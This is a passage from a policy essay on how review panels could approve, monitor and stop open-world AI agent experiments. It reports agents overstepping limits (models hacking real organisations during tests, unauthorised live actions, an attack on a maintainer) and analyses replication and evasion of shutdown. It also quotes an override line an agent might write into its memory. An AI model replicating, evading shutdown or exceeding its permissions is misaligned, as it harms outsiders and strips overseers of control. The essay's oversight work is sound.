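- **Shutdown.** The operator explains who can stop the agents, what would make them do so, and how long it would take at three in the morning. The plan also covers customers who have paid for something that has not arrived.
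- **Compensation.** The operator says how much money is available for people who suffer losses and how they can claim it.

The panel should ask operators to demonstrate some of their answers. For example, any operator can write that the agents have a kill switch, so a panel member should watch someone use it. The panel should also assess the parts of an agent together. The Guidelines warn that combining genetic sequences from several sources can produce an organism more dangerous than any of the originals. Similarly, a language model, an email account and a payment page are each ordinary, but together they can make an agent that begs strangers for money.

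A panel could copy the NIH draft's reporting rules for problems that arise during the experiment. Under the draft, a laboratory would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full account within 30 days, and it would publish the final report. It could also report some near misses confidentially, and NIH would not use those reports to punish it unless an organism had escaped or infected someone. An OpenLife agent's use of an unsolicited API key would be a good example of a near miss that other operators could learn from.

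### How much could outsiders lose?

Suppose a start-up wants to test whether agents can support themselves by attracting a following. It plans to release twenty agents for 60 days, each with $500 and its own token. The budget in its application is $10,000, which is the most the start-up can lose through the agents' spending if they cannot borrow.

Outsiders could lose much more. If they buy a net $40,000 of each agent's token, then

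third-party exposure = 20 × $40,000 = $800,000

or 80 times the budget. "Net" means the amount outsiders have paid for tokens minus the amount they have received by selling them back. If every token became worthless, outsiders as a group would have lost $800,000.

A token's market value is usually larger than the amount outsiders have paid in. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. Suppose one agent's token has a supply of one billion and someone has just bought a few at a twentieth of a cent each. The market value is then $500,000, even if outsiders have put in only $40,000. Part of the $500,000 belongs to the agent. Much of the rest is a paper gain that the holders could not all collect, because the price would fall as they sold. A crash could wipe out nearly all of the market value, but outsiders would lose at most the $40,000 they paid in. Market value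 can also make the danger look too small. After the crash it might be only $300, even though buyers had lost up to $40,000.

The net figure doesn't show how losses are divided among outsiders. If snipers take $15,000 in profit from each token and the net figure is still $40,000, everyone else must have paid in a net $55,000 per token, or $1.1 million across the twenty agents. Those buyers could lose all of it, even though outsiders as a group could lose only $800,000. A panel that cares mainly about ordinary buyers should ask for both numbers.

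A sale could raise more than the forecast $40,000. The start-up could program each sale to stop at that amount and prevent the agents from issuing more tokens. Without such a cap, the panel cannot calculate an upper bound and should treat the exposure as unlimited. The panel should also count any copies that the plan allows. If each agent could launch one copy on the same terms, the exposure would double to $1.6 million.

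Tokens are only one source of loss. An agent may also take payment for orders it never delivers or leave bills unpaid. If each of the twenty agents could have $1,000 in undelivered orders, the total would rise by $20,000. Some harms, such as the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, can't sensibly be priced. The panel should record these separately, because leaving them out altogether would treat them as zero loss.

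### Sorting proposals into tiers

A panel could combine Jordan's grades with the delegated review in the NIH draft. Four tiers would probably be enough:

| Tier | What puts a proposal here | Review | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents only read, or they run in a closed test that someone has checked | Entry in the registry | Agents that search the web to answer benchmark questions |
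| 2 | A person approves messages to strangers, a deposit covers the whole financial exposure, and the agents can edit only their notes | One or two panel members | AI Village since its staff began approving messages |
| 3 | The agents contact strangers or publish without approval, could cost outsiders more than the deposit, or edit their own instructions | Full panel | OpenLife and MJ Rathbun |
| 4 | The agents can copy themselves, sell tokens to the public, or run where the operator cannot stop them | Full panel, after earlier test results and a period of public comment | Spore.fun |

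One feature is enough to move a proposal into a higher tier. A large deposit cannot move it back down if the agents publish without approval, since a deposit would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. The tiers depend on what the agents can do, so a proposal should stay in the higher tier if its operator only promises that the agents will not use an ability.

These rules may be too strict for small projects. Tally, the agent with a $100 card and a $39 guide, posts on social media. If nobody reads its posts before they go out, it belongs in Tier 3, and a full panel seems excessive for a business with 24 visitors. But its operator could move it to Tier 2 by reading a few posts a day and setting aside enough money for refunds. Most small operators could do the same, leaving the full panel free for larger or less supervised releases.

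The start-up's twenty agents belong in Tier 4 because they sell tokens, so the panel should ask whether the experiment needs token sales. The start-up wants to know whether agents can support themselves through a following, and they could try to do that by selling subscriptions or essays. If each agent could hold at most $500 in refundable payments, the exposure would be 20 × $500 = $10,000. The start-up could deposit that amount, have its staff approve messages and posts, and let the agents edit only their own notes. The revised plan would fit Tier 2. The start-up would learn nothing about token markets, which it did not set out to study.

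### Testing in stages

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in an economy sealed off from the human one. They add that an economy with no outside connection would be useless. One way they propose to seal it partially is to give agents a special currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. A panel could use this to create a middle stage, in which the agents deal with real people who have agreed to take part and could lose only a little.

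Anthropic's Project Vend is a good example of that middle stage. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked with customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. It lost money, let customers talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. Colleagues who knew they were dealing with an AI could laugh at that mistake and quickly correct it, but in an open release, strangers might have paid whoever happened to own an account with that name.

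Hosts who consent to a trial don't represent the general public. Anthropic's staff knew what a language model was, and some enjoyed trying to trick the shop's agent, which made them a harder test than most customers in that respect. But none of them was likely to mistake the agent for a human friend or invest their savings in it. *The Wall Street Journal* later hosted another version of the shop, and its journalists persuaded the agent to give away much of its stock. A panel should therefore ask for trials with more than one kind of host.

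Research on gene drives offers a precedent for moving from a closed test to an open one. A gene drive biases inheritance so that a particular genetic element becomes more common with each generation, and scientists hope to use it against mosquitoes that carry malaria. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes sets out four phases: laboratory work, confined trials, staged open releases, and long-term monitoring after deployment. Researchers and regulators review the results of each phase before deciding whether to begin the next.

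As a cautious first step, Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, released genetically modified male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. Because the mosquitoes were sterile and carried no gene drive, the team could practise a release and work with local people without any risk that the modification would persist. Operators could similarly make their first public agents unable to take payments or copy themselves, even if the final version will do both. Burkina Faso's government suspended the project in 2025, so a host's permission for an early stage does not guarantee permission for a later one.

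The NIH Guidelines are for contained research, but their questions about gene drives are also useful for releases. Reviewers consider whether anyone can predict what a modification will do, whether it could spread or persist if it escaped, and how researchers could reduce the risk. When uncertainty is high, researchers can start with stricter containment and relax it once they have safety data. A panel should take the same approach to agents with a new combination of abilities.

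A panel can use simple arithmetic to help decide how long a stage should last. If an agent sends n messages without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean messages, the rate could still be 1%. If the start-up's twenty agents each send 25 messages a day for 60 days, they will send 30,000 in total, and a 1% rate would mean 300 serious problems. To reduce that figure to 30, the start-up would need 3,000 clean messages in the earlier stage. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that strangers will treat the agents much as the hosts did and that one failure does not make another more likely.

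### Is the closed test really closed?

Releasing an agent in stages protects outsiders only if the early stages are as closed as the operator believes. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests of how well its models could break into computer systems were not closed. The tests used an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available. Models broke into the systems of three real organizations, which they mistook for part of the exercise.

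Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began looking for incidents in its evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest of the three incidents dated back to April, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, and it suspended all cybersecurity evaluations that could reach the public internet.

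Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The first search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts in which a model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

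A leading AI company and a specialist partner ran these tests, and both had good reason to keep the models contained. A start-up or hobbyist is unlikely to do better, so a written assurance in the application is not enough. Before a closed test begins, someone from outside the team should try to connect from the test environment to a harmless external server, and should try again after any change to the network. If several organisations share the work, the application should name one person responsible for keeping the test closed.

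The operator should also record the network traffic somewhere the agents cannot alter it. Anthropic was able to find the January incident seven months later because it had kept transcripts. It could not have relied on complaints, since the victims had noticed nothing. It is also safer to tell the agents to stop and alert a person at any sign that a system might be real than to tell them they have no internet access, since saying so does not close a connection.

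Some failures don't involve a leak. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Checking the boundary would not have prevented that incident. An operator who plans to give agents internet access needs to show what will limit them once they are online, and that limit must be stronger than an instruction.

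## How can a panel approve a system that changes itself?

A panel can approve the limits within which an agent may change and require new approval for anything beyond them. Existing ethics boards instead review each change. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), researchers must keep to the approved plan until the board approves a change, unless the change is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. Michigan State University tells its researchers that this requirement covers all changes to non-exempt research, "no matter how minor".

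Boards have a quicker procedure for minor changes, which one experienced member can approve alone. But HHS acknowledges that its human-research office and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have given different guidance on what counts as minor.

The number of changes would also overwhelm a board. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, a review of 100 British trials, reports that the UK's 64 research ethics committees handled 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, or about 112 each. If six agents each made one change a day that needed approval, they would produce 504 in twelve weeks, enough to occupy one committee for four and a half years. Approval is slow, too. *Streamlining R&D permission for substantial amendments to oncology clinical trials* (I'Anson, Smith and colleagues, 2015) found that permission to amend a cancer trial at one London hospital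 trust took an average of 41 days before the process was redesigned and 18 days afterward. An agent that rewrites its instructions every night would produce 18 more versions during even the shorter wait.

The exception for hazards is too narrow for release experiments because it protects only subjects. If an agent began insulting strangers, an operator who followed the rule strictly would need permission before rewriting its instructions to stop it. A panel should let operators immediately make any change that only restricts the agents, and report it afterwards. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* allows 14 business days for that report in most studies, but one day would be more sensible for agents.

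### Who makes the changes?

An operator's own changes, such as the deletion of OpenLife's clause against self-preservation, are the easiest to control, because a person decides to make them and can ask the panel for approval first.

An agent's changes to itself are harder to control because they can happen at any hour. Masumori and colleagues ran background programs alongside each OpenLife agent. One turned recent experience into a policy file, another proposed edits to the agent's description of itself, and a third wrote scripts for skills the agent lacked. The agent read its policy and self-description each time it woke, so an edit on Monday night could affect what it did on Tuesday. A seventh agent, kei, changed the project's code under human oversight, sometimes in response to requests from the other agents. The log should record who proposed, wrote and approved each change of that kind.

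What an agent reads in its environment changes it. After about ten weeks, the memory of the agent sami contained 2,690 items joined by 10,210 links, and some of the material came from strangers. Agents with identical code may behave differently after different experiences, as perhaps happened with Spore.fun's Adam and Eve, so a panel should not assume that one agent's test results apply to another with the same code.

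The company that supplies an agent's model can also change the agent without touching its files. Five of OpenLife's six agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that those companies could update or withdraw. The sixth, nyx, ran on a local copy of Google's Gemma, which stayed the same unless the researchers replaced it. A panel may therefore prefer local models for long studies, although they are often less capable.

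Even an agent whose model never changes can become less reliable. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated the working lives of agents in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, using ten memory systems and six models. At intervals they asked each agent questions with known answers. They distinguish four kinds of ageing:

- Compression: the agent summarises its history and drops a detail it will need later.
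- Interference: similar memories pile up, and the agent retrieves the wrong one, such as another client's budget.
- Revision: a fact changes, but the agent keeps using the old version or fails to update something calculated from it.
- Maintenance: the operator replaces the model or reorganises the memory, and the agent loses something it knew.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of a new model by comparing each run with a matching run that kept the old one. When they replaced the model that maintained a written memory, the memory lost facts it had previously kept. Systems that stored the original material and searched it were almost unaffected. Agents also became bad at tracking quantities that depend on many updates, such as how often a value had changed, even when they had the full history, though their answers could still sound normal.

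These tests measured memory, not harm, but they matter for an agent that deals with the public. An agent could forget that someone had asked it to stop messaging them, or lose track of how much it had spent that week. So the operator should not rely on the agent's memory for the opt-out list and the spending total, but keep them in ordinary software that checks each message and payment.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

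The FDA has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while the makers of AI devices expect to keep changing them. A 2022 law addressed this by letting companies submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the company can later make them without a new application.

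FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which FDA's 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It explains how often the company will make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve. If a change fails and the company cannot resolve the problem, the company records the failure and does not release the change.
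3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the company makes all of them.

One of the FDA's invented examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its ability to detect real emergencies within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained version passes the planned tests, the company can release it and update the label. If the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the company needs a new application to market it for that purpose, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

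A company usually needs a new application if it wants to change the plan or if it makes a listed change without following the protocol. If it departs from the plan, it can face legal action, including seizure of the product.

The company should test each new version against both the previous version and the original. This is the most useful detail for a panel because, if the company compared each version only with the previous one, many small declines could add up to a large one without any single change failing the test.

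These plans are still rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The FDA seems not to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, so it has little experience with anything like an agent. It will consider plans for automatic changes, and suggests that companies set boundaries on those changes.

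A heart monitor has a fixed purpose, so a panel can measure whether a new version makes fewer errors. OpenLife's agents had no assigned task, so a panel could not measure whether a new version of sami was an improvement, but it could check whether that version still respected a refusal, told people it was an agent, and stayed within its budget.

### A change plan for agents

A panel could adapt the FDA's approach by sorting changes into three groups. For permitted changes, the operator only has to keep a log. Notifiable changes must pass a set of tests before they take effect, and the operator sends the panel a weekly list of them. Forbidden changes need new approval, unless the approved plan already includes them.

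| What changes | Permitted | Notifiable | Forbidden without new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes about work and contacts | A new memory system or a mass deletion | Changes to logs, opt-out lists or spending records |
| Instructions | Daily plans and waking times | The agent's description of itself or its working methods | Rules on safety, disclosure or how to treat people |
| Tools | Scripts that run only inside the agent's own workspace | Tools that read new outside sources | Tools that send messages, take payments or rent computers |
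| Model | None | An update by the supplier, or a replacement chosen by the operator | A replacement chosen by the agent |
| Money | Spending within the limit | New prices for approved products | A higher limit, a top-up or a new kind of product |
| Offspring | Stored backups that do not run | A restart from a backup after a crash | Any additional running copy |

Under these rules, OpenLife's agents could have set their own waking times. The researchers would have had to notify the panel that Sami had rewritten its description of itself. They would have needed approval to delete the safety clause and to start paying a basic income. Spore.fun's developers would also have needed approval to launch seven candidate tokens at once, because that exposed buyers to a new way of losing money.

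The tests might consist of 50 situations, such as a stranger refusing an offer, someone asking whether the agent is human, or an email containing another person's password. A new version should do at least as well as both the original and its predecessor. If each version could fail one more test than the last, then after twenty changes the agent could fail twenty more tests than the original.

Suppliers may update a model without warning. The operator should rerun the tests on a schedule, perhaps daily, and pause the agents if the results get worse.

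An agent's memory can act as instructions. An agent that may edit only its notes can still write "ignore people who ask me to stop" in them, and may obey that when it next reads them. The operator should therefore enforce the most important limits outside the model, where editing a file cannot change them. The operator should also save every version of every file in storage that the agent cannot reach, to be able to tell when an instruction appeared, which MJ Rathbun's operator could not do.

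### Would the tests catch a bad change?

Sometimes no test before release can distinguish a safe change from a harmful one. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, describe an agent that proposes a new rule for who may access part of a computer system. The rule passes every check on stored requests. In one possible future it stays safe, but in another, different people start using the system and the rule harms a small group of them. If the records available at approval are identical in both cases, no reviewer can tell which will happen.

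This puts a floor under the reviewer's error rate. Suppose a reviewer who sees that record approves the change with probability p, rejects it with probability q and declines to decide with probability r. The three add up to 1, so p + q = 1 − r. In the harmful future, approval is the mistake, and in the safe one, rejection is. At least one of p and q must be half of their sum or more, so

worst error rate ≥ (1 − r) / 2

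A reviewer who abstains 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two futures. Reading the record more carefully does not help, because it does not contain the information needed to tell the two futures apart.

Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments to demonstrate this. Each pair had identical public records over 50 rounds of updates but opposite outcomes. Nine methods of offline checking made the same decisions for both deployments in every pair, which follows mathematically from the identical records. The pairs were constructed to be indistinguishable, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. The result matters for an agent that passes all its tests, since a panel can easily reject a begging agent that fails half of them.

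Evidence collected after the release can settle the question, but a lot of it may be needed. Behera and Payal also built a monitor that records whether each interaction caused harm and which group the affected person belonged to. It approves a change only when the plausible range for every group's harm rate is at or below a threshold, rejects it when any group's range is above the threshold, and otherwise makes no decision. With 20,000 attempted observations per deployment, it classified all 272 pairs correctly. In a harder test, it became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 combinations of conditions. It was slower when the affected group was rare, when the harm rate was close to the threshold, or when half the outcomes were missing.

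A panel should approve a notifiable change provisionally. The operator should then read a sample of what the new version does, deliberately including uncommon groups. For example, if 2% of the people an agent writes to are in distress, a random sample of 50 messages would contain about one message to such a person.

### Monitoring boards

Medical researchers also need to decide whether to continue a study before all its results are in. Large clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who do not work on the trial. In many trials the patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the real treatment, but the board can find out. It reviews the results at set times and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

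The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Many doctors already believed that such drugs saved lives. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of them on the advice of the trial's board, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

A trial's stopping rules usually cover harm, overwhelming benefit, and futility (when the trial is unlikely to answer its question). The rules must account for repeated looks at the data. If researchers test a useless drug five times as results accumulate, using the ordinary 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence to stop for benefit early in a trial. They often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm, because continuing a harmful trial is worse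 than stopping a safe one.

Release experiments can use even more cautious rules, since pausing an agent for a day costs little. They also need faster ones. A monitoring board may meet every few months, but Rathbun published its attack within hours. Software should make the first response, and a person who does not work for the operator should decide what happens next. For a study with six agents, each with $600 for twelve weeks, a first draft might be:

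- Spending: the payment service blocks any payment that would take an agent above $50 in a week. Two blocked attempts in a day pause the agent. Sales stop when the money that customers could claim back reaches the size of the deposit.
- Complaints: a credible report of a threat, a false accusation or a financial loss pauses all six agents. Three lesser complaints in a week about one agent pause that agent.
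- Replication: an unapproved running copy ends the experiment, and the operator revokes every password and key. An attempt to rent a server without permission pauses all the agents.
- Loss of contact: the agents' credentials expire every 12 hours unless a person renews them. If the logs stop arriving for an hour, the agents pause.

The exact numbers are guesses that a panel should adjust as it learns, and they matter less than some other details. A person must renew the credentials, because a script would keep renewing them after the operator had lost interest. Complaints should go to an address the agents cannot read, because an agent that can be paused over complaints may try to talk people out of making them. Most complaints should pause an experiment rather than end it, partly because hostile people may file false ones to shut it down.

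The operator may tighten these rules during the run but should need the panel's approval to loosen them. OpenLife's researchers made the decision to replace the fixed balance with an allowance, and they were the people who most wanted the experiment to continue. Expiring credentials work only while the agent depends on them, and an agent with copies of itself on other people's machines may not need them.

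### What do twelve quiet weeks prove?

Suppose the six agents finish their twelve weeks without a serious incident. That is 72 agent-weeks. If each has the same unknown probability p of a serious incident, and they are all independent, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^72

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^72 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%. The 3/n shortcut gives almost the same answer, 3/72 or 4.2%. The true rate could be zero, but the run does not rule out a rate of one serious incident per 25 agent-weeks.

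The start-up that wanted to release twenty agents for 60 days would run them for about 171 agent-weeks. At a rate of 4% per agent-week, it could expect about seven serious incidents. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 agent-weeks without a serious incident, which would take six agents nearly ten years.

The calculation is also optimistic for a study like OpenLife, because its agents joined at different times and 72 is the most agent-weeks it could have had. The result depends on what counts as a serious incident. If a panel included the time the agent liv used an API key from an unsolicited email, there would be one incident in 72 agent-weeks, and the bound would rise to about 6.4%. The panel has to define a serious incident before the run, or the operator will be tempted to define it afterwards.

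Contact between agents undermines the assumption of independence, because a false belief or a bad idea could spread through the group. OpenLife's agents replied to one another more as their number grew, and sometimes got into self-reinforcing loops. Contact can also prevent incidents, as when one agent warned the others about a fraudulent marketplace. Either way, six agents do not provide six separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case where all six would fail together or not at all, twelve weeks provide only twelve observations.

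Self-modification undermines the assumption of a constant rate. If the agents changed substantially at the end of week eight, the earlier weeks are evidence about agents that no longer exist. Only the last four weeks, or 24 agent-weeks, apply to the current version. The same formula gives very different bounds depending on what a panel assumes:

| Assumption | Independent observations | 95% upper bound |
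|---|---|---|
| Every agent-week is independent and the agents never change | 72 | 4.1% per agent-week |
| The agents changed after week eight | 24 | 11.7% per agent-week |
| The agents fail together | 12 | 22.1% per week for the group |
| The agents changed after week eight and fail together | 4 | 52.7% per week for the group |

Most studies probably fall between the first row and the last. More sophisticated statistics do not solve the problem. Behera and Payal's monitor lets an operator check the results after every observation without the false alarms that repeated checks usually cause, but it still assumes independent outcomes and a stable rate of harm within each group. Masumori and colleagues rightly describe OpenLife's uneventful record as "no safety guarantee".

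A panel should ask operators to report both the total number of clean agent-weeks and the number since the last notifiable or newly approved change. The second number will always stay low for an agent that changes its working methods every night, but its operator can still gather evidence about the limits placed on the agent. If a payment service blocks 300 excessive payments in a row, and the attempts are varied enough, its failure rate is at most about 1% by the same 95% standard. The operator can run that test in an afternoon before the release, and the result stays valid when the agent changes, as long as the agent cannot edit the payment service.

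## Can a panel stop agents that run on many people's machines?

A panel can usually stop these agents today, but it can't count on doing so once copies have spread. The agents in the best-documented releases depend on models, accounts and servers that identifiable people control, and losing one or two of these would stop them. If an agent had its own money, a model that ran locally and copies on strangers' machines, it might be impossible for anyone to stop. A panel has the most influence before the release, while the operator still controls everything.

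### What a stop order assumes

A panel that orders an operator to stop an experiment assumes that it can reach the operator and that the operator knows about all the agents and can stop them. Even an honest operator may have lost control of a wallet or not know about a copy of an agent.

If an agent keeps its passwords and wallet key in a TEE, the operator cannot empty the wallet or log in to the agent's accounts, but whoever owns the machine can still unplug it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists a TEE's protections, and none of them keeps the machine running. Allen and colleagues treat availability as a separate property, which blockchains are designed to provide.

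A TEE can prove which code it is running, and this can even help a panel. If the published code contains a shutdown command or an end date, the panel can use the proof to confirm before release that the running program has it too, and to check later that nobody has changed the program. Someone on the panel still has to read the code, because the proof doesn't show that the program is safe.

An operator who rented a computer for an agent can end the rental. But if the agent rented the computer with its own money, the operator may not know it exists. The host can still switch it off, but someone has to find the host first. The host may be a stranger in another country who doesn't know what the computer is doing.

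Each copy of an agent adds to the work of stopping it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for giving agents legally defined authority, repeats a point from Alan Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. It proposes a "legal kill switch" that lets the person who gave an agent its authority revoke it, which also cancels every credential derived from that authority, including those of the sub-agents. One revocation can then block every copy, but only at services that check the credentials. A public blockchain checks whether a payment has a valid signature, so it would still accept one signed with the agent's own key.

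### Who can still act

If the operator cannot stop an agent alone, several others may be able to help:

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Close the account through which the agent calls its model, which disables every copy using that account | Stop an agent whose model runs on a local machine |
| Host | Switch off the machine, however much money the agent has | Stop copies on other hosts |
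| Payment service or token issuer | Block payments or freeze a balance | Stop an agent on servers it has already paid for |
| Social platform | Close the accounts through which the agent reaches people | Stop the program or its activity elsewhere |
| Operator | Revoke credentials, stop adding money, and identify the known hosts and copies | Revoke keys that only the agent holds |

The company that supplies an agent's model can often stop the agent fastest. Three companies together could have disabled five of OpenLife's six agents, but none could have stopped the sixth, nyx, which ran on a local model. A panel that prefers local models for their stability gives up the option of having a supplier stop the agent.

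A model is also hard to recall after its release. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that preventing people from running a dangerous model could become effectively impossible if it is public and small enough to run on unmonitored computers. If only a limited group has the model, authorities might still be able to stop it from spreading further.

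Cryptocurrency is easier to block than many people think. Allen and colleagues note that the new payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. A review panel has no authority to order a freeze, so it would probably need a court or government agency to request one.

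In any study that allows copies, a panel could also require an agent and its copies to draw on a single wallet set up by the developer. The developer could then hinder every copy by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues describe this arrangement and two others, in which each copy has its own wallet, or keeps a private wallet and pays some of its surplus into a shared one. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them, at least at first.

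### When could agents outlast attempts to stop them?

Agents could survive attempts to stop them if they met both of Qu and colleagues' conditions: their expected revenue at least covers their operating cost, and they replicate faster than they are taken down. An agent that replicates quickly but loses money needs someone to keep funding it. Even running out of money may not stop it permanently. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by adding money to its wallet, even decades later.

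The replication condition describes the average outcome. When there are few copies, chance also matters, because hosts may happen to remove them all before they multiply. A simple birth-death model, which biologists use for small populations, shows how large this effect is.

Suppose each running copy launches an average of 0.5 new copies a day, and hosts remove each copy at a rate of 0.3 a day. The expected population then grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a day. Starting from N copies, after t days it is

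N × e^(0.2t)

The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 days.

Let q be the chance that the descendants of one copy eventually die out, along with the copy itself. The next event in that copy's life is a removal with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, or a replication with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. After a replication there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

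q = 0.375 + 0.625q²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.6. When replication is faster than removal, the smaller one is correct, so the line from a single copy has a 60% chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.6^10, or about 0.006.

A panel would not have long to act. If an agent starts as one copy, its expected population reaches ten after 11.5 days, counting lineages that have died out. Among surviving lineages, the average reaches ten in less than eight days, so someone who reads the logs once a week could easily miss the best chance to intervene.

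Waiting also makes the cleanup larger. Suppose hosts raise the removal rate to 0.7, which halves the expected population every 3.5 days. If they start when there are ten copies, they would have to remove about 35 in total, because some copies replicate before anyone finds them. After 30 days of growth from one copy, the expected population is about 400. Hosts would then have to remove about 1,400 copies in total, and the expected population would take another month to fall to one.

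These rates are invented, although the growth they produce is not absurd. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, project that a small AI model spreading across household devices might double in a matter of days. The model also makes several assumptions:

- The rates never change. In reality, hosts might remove copies faster as they learn to recognise them.
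- Machines and money never run out. A real population would eventually slow down for lack of one or the other.
- Removal keeps pace with the population. A team that could remove only 20 copies a day would make progress against fewer than 40, but above 40 it would fall further behind each day.
- Each copy survives or fails independently. If ten copies share a model account, the supplier can disable them all at once, and the 0.006 is much too low.

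When copies of an agent can fail together, a trial without incidents is weaker evidence of safety, but the copies are easier to recall. As a safeguard, an operator can deliberately give every copy the same model account, wallet and parent credential, so that a panel has to shut off only one thing to stop them all.

The case for stopping early doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a panel waits for proof of harm, it may have to deal with ten copies instead of one. It should therefore end an experiment once it finds an unapproved copy, even if that copy has done nothing wrong.

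### How dependent are today's agents?

The evidence from actual releases is more reassuring than the birth-death model. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not free an agent from the models and servers it runs on. Spore.fun's agents needed the social network X to reach buyers, and their developers kept a kill switch. OpenLife's researchers created the agents' accounts and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues write that an agent cannot yet obtain an identity or a wallet on its own.

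Masumori and colleagues see this dependence as a possible source of safety, because an agent that needs budgets, platforms, human oversight and recognition from other agents has reasons to get along with those who provide them. They may be right, but the dependence helps a panel only if the providers will withdraw their support when asked. OpenLife's researchers kept the agents going with a daily allowance when the money ran out.

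The evidence about replication also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks an agent would need to complete to copy itself. The models were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies there and keep access to the machines. Allen and colleagues relied on that work when they wrote in August 2026 that replication onto outside infrastructure remained out of reach. Two months later, Zhou and Freeman reported that models had replicated from end to end in Anthropic's simplified tests. They warned that copies on household devices would have no central point to shut off.

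Before approving a release, a panel should establish what the proposed agent depends on, rather than assume it will be easy to stop because OpenLife's agents were. Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents, since some people will release them anyway. They are probably right, but a panel can still insist that the experiments operators bring to it remain stoppable.

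### Safeguards before release

The most effective safeguard is a ban on unapproved replication. In the birth-death model, if the replication rate is zero, any takedown rate above zero will eventually remove every agent. The operator should enforce the ban by making the agent unable to rent machines or export keys, not just by telling it not to copy itself. If a study needs copies, the operator should cap their number and keep a list of where each one runs and who can switch it off. Studies of open-ended replication should be run as closed tests.

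The panel also needs to see a demonstration that the shutdown works. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, lets a human owner freeze any agent at any time. *AESP* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on the surrounding software keeping the agent away from the functions that sign payments. If the agent can call those functions directly, it can bypass the payment rules. The panel cannot tell from a diagram of the protocol whether a particular operator has set this up correctly.

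Someone other than the usual engineer should test the shutdown on the actual installation, with as many copies of the agent running as the plan allows. Afterwards, that person should check that the programs have ended, that the wallet can no longer make payments, and that nothing has restarted by the next day. A successful test shows that the operator can stop the copies on its list, but not that the list includes every copy.

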